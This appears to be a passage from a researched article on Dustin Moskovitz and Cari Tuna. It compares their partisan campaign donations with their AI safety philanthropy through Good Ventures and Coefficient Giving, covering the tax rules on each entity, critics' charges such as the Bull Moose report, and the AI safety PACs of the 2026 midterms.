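RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026) includes the best evidence about Moskovitz, a New York Times analysis of the 20 biggest midterm donors. Neither Moskovitz nor Tuna was among the top seven, who had each given at least $67.6 million by late August. That rules out very little, because the couple's disclosed donations have never reached that level in any cycle.

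A count from August also misses gifts made late in the campaign, and more than half of what Moskovitz gave Future Forward PAC in 2020 seems to have come after 14 October. Gifts from the same weeks of 2026 would appear in the post-election reports, which committees had to file by 3 December. Until someone adds up those gifts, it is not possible to say whether the couple gave more or less than in 2024.

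Other technology donors have increased their spending. Schleifer wrote in 2024 that Moskovitz wanted to beat back "the Andreessens and Musks of the world", and Moskovitz outspent Andreessen by about $8 million in the 2024 cycle. By August 2026, Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and their firm had together given $115.3 million, more than any other donor on the list, and Musk had given $90.5 million.

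## How the political giving relates to the AI safety funding

Moskovitz and Tuna make their campaign gifts with their own money. The AI safety grants come mostly from their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving. Tax law bars the foundation from funding election campaigns, but it allows Moskovitz and Tuna to make decisions about both the campaign gifts and the grants.

### Which entity may do what

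Coefficient Giving is a group of organisations. Its *Our Structure* lists the entities that award the grants Coefficient Giving recommends, and two others that employ most of its staff but award no grants. The last column of this table shows how general US tax law applies to each entity.

| Entity | Legal form | Role | May it support candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | 501(c)(3) private foundation | Awards grants | No |
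| Coefficient Giving Advisors | 501(c)(3) public charity | Awards grants | No |
| Donor-advised funds | Accounts at 501(c)(3) charities | Award grants | No |
| Coefficient Giving Action Fund | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Awards grants | Yes, if this isn't its main activity |
| Coefficient Giving Research | 501(c)(3) research nonprofit | Studies causes and past grants | No |
| Coefficient Giving LLC | Company | Investigates and recommends grants | Makes no grants |
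| Moskovitz and Tuna | Private individuals | Give in their own names | Yes |

Section 501(c)(3) bars charities from intervening in elections but allows them to work on policy. Good Ventures can pay for research on how to regulate AI, and its grantees can brief officials from either party. Public charities can also lobby for particular bills, within limits. Private foundations owe a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying, which in practice prevents them from doing it.

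The Action Fund has the most freedom because it may lobby without limit and do some election work. InfluenceWatch calls it the network's "political arm". Its best-known campaign supported California's 2022 pandemic ballot measure. Tax law treats such support as lobbying, not as support for a candidate.

These rules apply to the organisations, but the people who run them may give to any campaign as private citizens. Tuna chairs the boards of Coefficient Giving LLC and Coefficient Giving Research, and Moskovitz sits on both. The couple hold two of the four seats on each board.

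Moskovitz and Tuna also control most of the money. According to Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures had no employees of its own in 2025 and relied on the advisers' staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that this was deliberate, because the couple wanted research that other donors could use too. But Good Ventures can decline a recommendation, and few other donors could replace its funding. Moskovitz has described his own vote as "non-controlling" and said that his apparent power comes from the lack of other funders. That may be true of the formal structure, but it makes little practical difference to a grantee who needs Good Ventures' money.

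### The size of the two streams

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing more people and organisations into the field), according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Moskovitz's disclosed political gifts for the two-year 2024 election cycle totalled $50.7 million, less than a third of that amount. The 2024 AI commitments also exceed all the couple's known federal political gifts since 2016 combined.

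A single AI safety grant can now nearly match a large political gift. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, in November 2025. Moskovitz probably gave Future Forward PAC about $38 million in the 2024 cycle.

The comparison is rough. Some of the $168 million may have come from donors other than the couple, and its description doesn't mention policy grants, which could be on top of that amount. Adding up published grants would give too low a figure, because some AI safety grants are not public, according to a note in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The political total leaves out gifts to nonprofits that don't disclose their donors. But even if the couple secretly gave another $50 million in the 2024 cycle, as Schleifer's sources claimed they had for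 2020, that total would be well below $168 million.

The gap is probably growing. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion in grants across all causes in 2025, an increase of over 50 percent, and Smith reports that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Moskovitz's political giving was almost the same in 2024 as in 2020.

### Did AI policy motivate the campaign gifts?

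Most of the evidence suggests that AI safety didn't motivate the couple's political giving, at least at first. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the organisation became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, so the couple's advisers were already thinking about it around the time of the couple's 2016 essay, "Compelled to Act". But Digital Trends reported that the reasons the couple gave then were polarisation and Trump's campaign. They may have left a motive out of the essay, but there was also very little federal AI policy to influence in 2016.

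The timing of the gifts fits the couple's stated reasons better than it fits an AI agenda. They gave heavily in the three elections in which Trump ran for president and apparently much less in the midterms between them. AI became far more prominent in politics between 2020 and 2024, and their AI funding was large by then, but Moskovitz's political total hardly changed.

The choice of recipients also suggests that the donations weren't an attempt to buy influence over AI policy. The recipients include an environmental group, a union-backed turnout effort and a super PAC that picks its ads by testing which ones persuade voters. A donor with that aim would more likely have looked for candidates who cared about AI policy.

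The best evidence for a connection is a February 2024 meeting between Moskovitz and President Biden at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco, which Schleifer reported in Puck. The two had never met before, although Schleifer thought Moskovitz had probably done more than any other donor to put Biden in office. The meeting's ostensible purpose was to discuss AI safety, which had preoccupied Moskovitz for a year or two. But Schleifer thought it was obvious, though unspoken, that Biden's side hoped the couple would again give as much as in 2020. The couple's $929,000 cheque to Biden's campaign followed soon afterwards. Moskovitz told Schleifer that he and Tuna had been excited to meet Biden and thank him for his work.

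This is weak evidence that AI policy was the reason for the gift. Moskovitz had given Future Forward PAC almost $46 million to help Biden in 2020, so AI policy isn't needed to explain another donation in 2024. Biden had also signed his main executive order on AI in October 2023, four months before he and Moskovitz met. Schleifer doesn't report that Moskovitz asked for a policy or that Biden promised one, and the remark about the unspoken purpose is Schleifer's own reading.

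The meeting is much better evidence about access. Few people who worry about AI safety get to explain their concerns to a president in person, and Moskovitz's past donations very likely helped him get the invitation. His political giving may therefore have helped the cause of AI safety even if he gave for other reasons.

A similar argument concerns staff. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* is about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Two of the center's senior people, Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan, joined the Biden administration in early 2021. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, mentions the couple's donations to Democrats alongside the Horizon Institute for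 Public Service, whose fellows work on technology policy in federal agencies and congressional offices with Open Philanthropy's support.

Moskovitz helped elect an administration that then hired people from a think tank his foundation had funded. The campaign gifts did not necessarily get them their jobs. Matheny, for example, had already run the intelligence agencies' research arm before Open Philanthropy funded the think tank. The two kinds of giving could also reinforce each other without anyone planning it, since political donations can help elect a sympathetic government, which then needs experts like those the think tank employs.

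The Washington Examiner also points to a financial interest. Moskovitz was a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. An Open Philanthropy spokesman has called it "misguided" to think that such interests motivate the organisation, its funders or its grantees. It is reasonable to ask about the investment, but it is more relevant to Moskovitz's AI policy grants than to his gifts to Democrats.

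### The charge that it is all one operation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a version of this charge in November 2025. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said had spent $1 billion on propaganda (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI, the risk that it could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest.

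The funding is real, but Sacks's evidence that it changed public opinion is weak. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap is almost no evidence of one group of donors' influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (the movement to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good), told Roytburg that most people's worries about AI are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the risks these donors fund work on.

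Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential and "unprecedented risks", and that leaders of both parties shared this view. "We support thoughtful nonpartisan work to help manage those risks," the spokesperson said. The spokesperson was describing the grants, not the couple's personal donations, which are plainly partisan.

In March 2026 Sacks wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media group. Sacks doesn't mention Moskovitz in the quoted posts.

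In late April 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, went further and counted the political gifts and the philanthropy together in *The $43 Billion Machine*. The paper describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic, with Moskovitz at its centre. According to the summary, his "Coefficient Giving" has distributed $3.9 billion in grants "while making $135 million in political donations", all to Democrats.

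Bull Moose's figure of $135 million is about right for the couple. Their disclosed federal gifts were between $23.5 million and $25.2 million in 2016, about $50.3 million in 2020 and $50.7 million in 2024, and Tuna gave about $2 million more for the 2018 midterms. These add up to roughly $127 million or $128 million, and Moskovitz's gifts in midterm years could easily account for the rest. But Bull Moose may have reached $135 million by adding $50 million each for 2020 and 2024 to the $35 million that The Forward reported for 2016. If so, its total is reasonable partly by luck, because the $35 million was a sum of pledges.

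"All to Democrats" is also fair, since even R4C16, the super PAC run by Republicans, supported Clinton.

FEC reports list Moskovitz and Tuna, not Coefficient Giving, as the donors of the political contributions. Good Ventures would have broken the law by making these donations and could have lost its tax exemption.

Bull Moose's larger totals are more misleading. The $43 billion combines $5.9 billion that the whole network has spent with $37.8 billion that its members have pledged, so most of it has not been given yet. Bull Moose counts $611 million of the $5.9 billion, about a tenth, as political giving. Yet the Bull Moose Project said in its press release that the groups have spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". That could be true only if nearly all the philanthropy were left-wing politics. Coefficient Giving's grants also pay for malaria prevention, vaccines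 and farm animal welfare, and the AI safety commitments were only about a quarter of what it directed in 2024.

The New York Post reported these figures with little scrutiny. The blogger Nick Heer calls the article "deceptive even for them" in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. He objects mostly that the Post left out some of the interests involved. Bull Moose shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. The Post also quoted the head of Build American AI without explaining that Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by AI investors and executives, runs that group.

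Heer is right that readers should have known this, but the omission doesn't make the $135 million figure wrong. The Post itself made an error when it described the $611 million as including donations to AI safety organisations, whereas Bull Moose's summary presents that sum as political giving.

Neither the couple nor Coefficient Giving appears to have replied publicly to the Bull Moose report.

### Do the couple's politics limit the AI grants?

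Critics on the right say that AI safety money serves the Democrats. Some people in AI safety worry that the couple's politics keep money away from conservatives who could help.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre. Habryka attributed this to Moskovitz's role in the Democratic Party, and thought the restriction would polarise AI policy by giving organisations a reason to avoid conservatives. Habryka pieced the claim together from second-hand accounts, and was not a neutral observer, because Lightcone had lost its funding from Open Philanthropy.

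Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking, confirmed part of Habryka's account after the 2024 election. In *lukeprog’s quick takes*, he said that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He called the boundaries fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had claimed. Good Ventures still funded plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, including the Horizon fellowships, and his team regularly recommended right-leaning projects to other donors. Millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for such work, but after years of searching, his team had found only a few projects it thought good enough.

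Habryka doubted that other donors could fill the gap, estimating that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, especially for AI policy, and Habryka conceded that the share there could be substantially lower. Past funding decisions can also contribute to a shortage of good projects. People don't start organisations they expect nobody to fund, so Muehlhauser's search would have found few such organisations even if capable founders existed.

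Muehlhauser didn't explain why Good Ventures was reluctant, and Moskovitz's own comments only partly explain it. He wrote them on his Effective Altruism Forum page in 2024, when Good Ventures was withdrawing from some smaller causes. He said that giving has downsides besides the money spent, and his first example was "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work". He called that work "a stressful side hustle" and "arguably not even EA", and had hoped it would not recur.

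Moskovitz was describing a burden of the political work itself, which he was willing to bear because he believed in that work. He didn't say that his partisan profile limits the AI grants. He also treated the political work as separate from effective altruism, which suggests that he gives to Democrats for other reasons. Still, he described his energy for such burdens as finite, so the political work could leave him less willing to defend controversial grants.

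His other comments are more relevant to conservative groups. "I do want agency over our grants," he wrote, adding that he no longer wanted to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He said others had described this as a concern about reputation, but he cared about his own responsibility for what his money did. A donor who thinks this way and regards Trump's politics as harmful will probably decline to fund some conservative advocacy, whether or not he also donates to Democrats. On this reading, his political views influence both his campaign gifts and his grants, but the gifts themselves don't limit the grants.

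In October 2025 Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures was now open to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, though it didn't expect this to make a huge difference in practice.

### The AI committees of 2026

In the 2026 midterms, the couple could combine their political giving and AI safety funding more directly, because there were now political committees devoted to AI safety. The main group supporting that cause was Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded it in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. It has three super PACs: one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. By the spring, the Democratic one had spent roughly $1.6 million backing Representative Valerie Foushee of North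 Carolina.

Anthropic, which had given $20 million, was Public First Action's only disclosed donor in the spring, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million on 21 July and said that neither donation could be used to influence elections.

Most of the remaining money came from anonymous donors. The group had raised more than $80 million before Anthropic's second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, so more than $60 million must have come from other donors. At least some of that money went toward elections. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, the nonprofit had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million by April, none of which could have come from Anthropic.

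There is no first-hand evidence that Moskovitz or Tuna supplied any of this money. They are obvious people to suspect because they are rich, care about AI safety and have given to super PACs for a decade. But all their known federal gifts have been on the Democratic side, and Public First Action also helps elect Republicans, which is a reason to doubt that they gave.

Moskovitz and Tuna could have avoided that problem by giving to the Democratic super PAC directly, but then its reports would have named them. Six individuals had given directly to the three super PACs by the April reports. Transformer names three of them, including Jan Leike, a senior researcher at Anthropic. The largest individual donor was Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Neither Moskovitz nor Tuna can have given more than that directly by then, and $500,000 is a tiny amount by Moskovitz's standards.

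The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (late September 2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors for the midterms. Moskovitz and Tuna are not among the main donors it names. We can infer little from their absence, because the study is about the industry and might not count a philanthropist who gave for other reasons.

Tax filings may later answer part of the question. If the Coefficient Giving Action Fund gave money to Public First Action in 2026, it will have to list the grant on its tax form, probably in 2027. If Moskovitz or Tuna gave personally, neither they nor the nonprofit will ever have to publish it.
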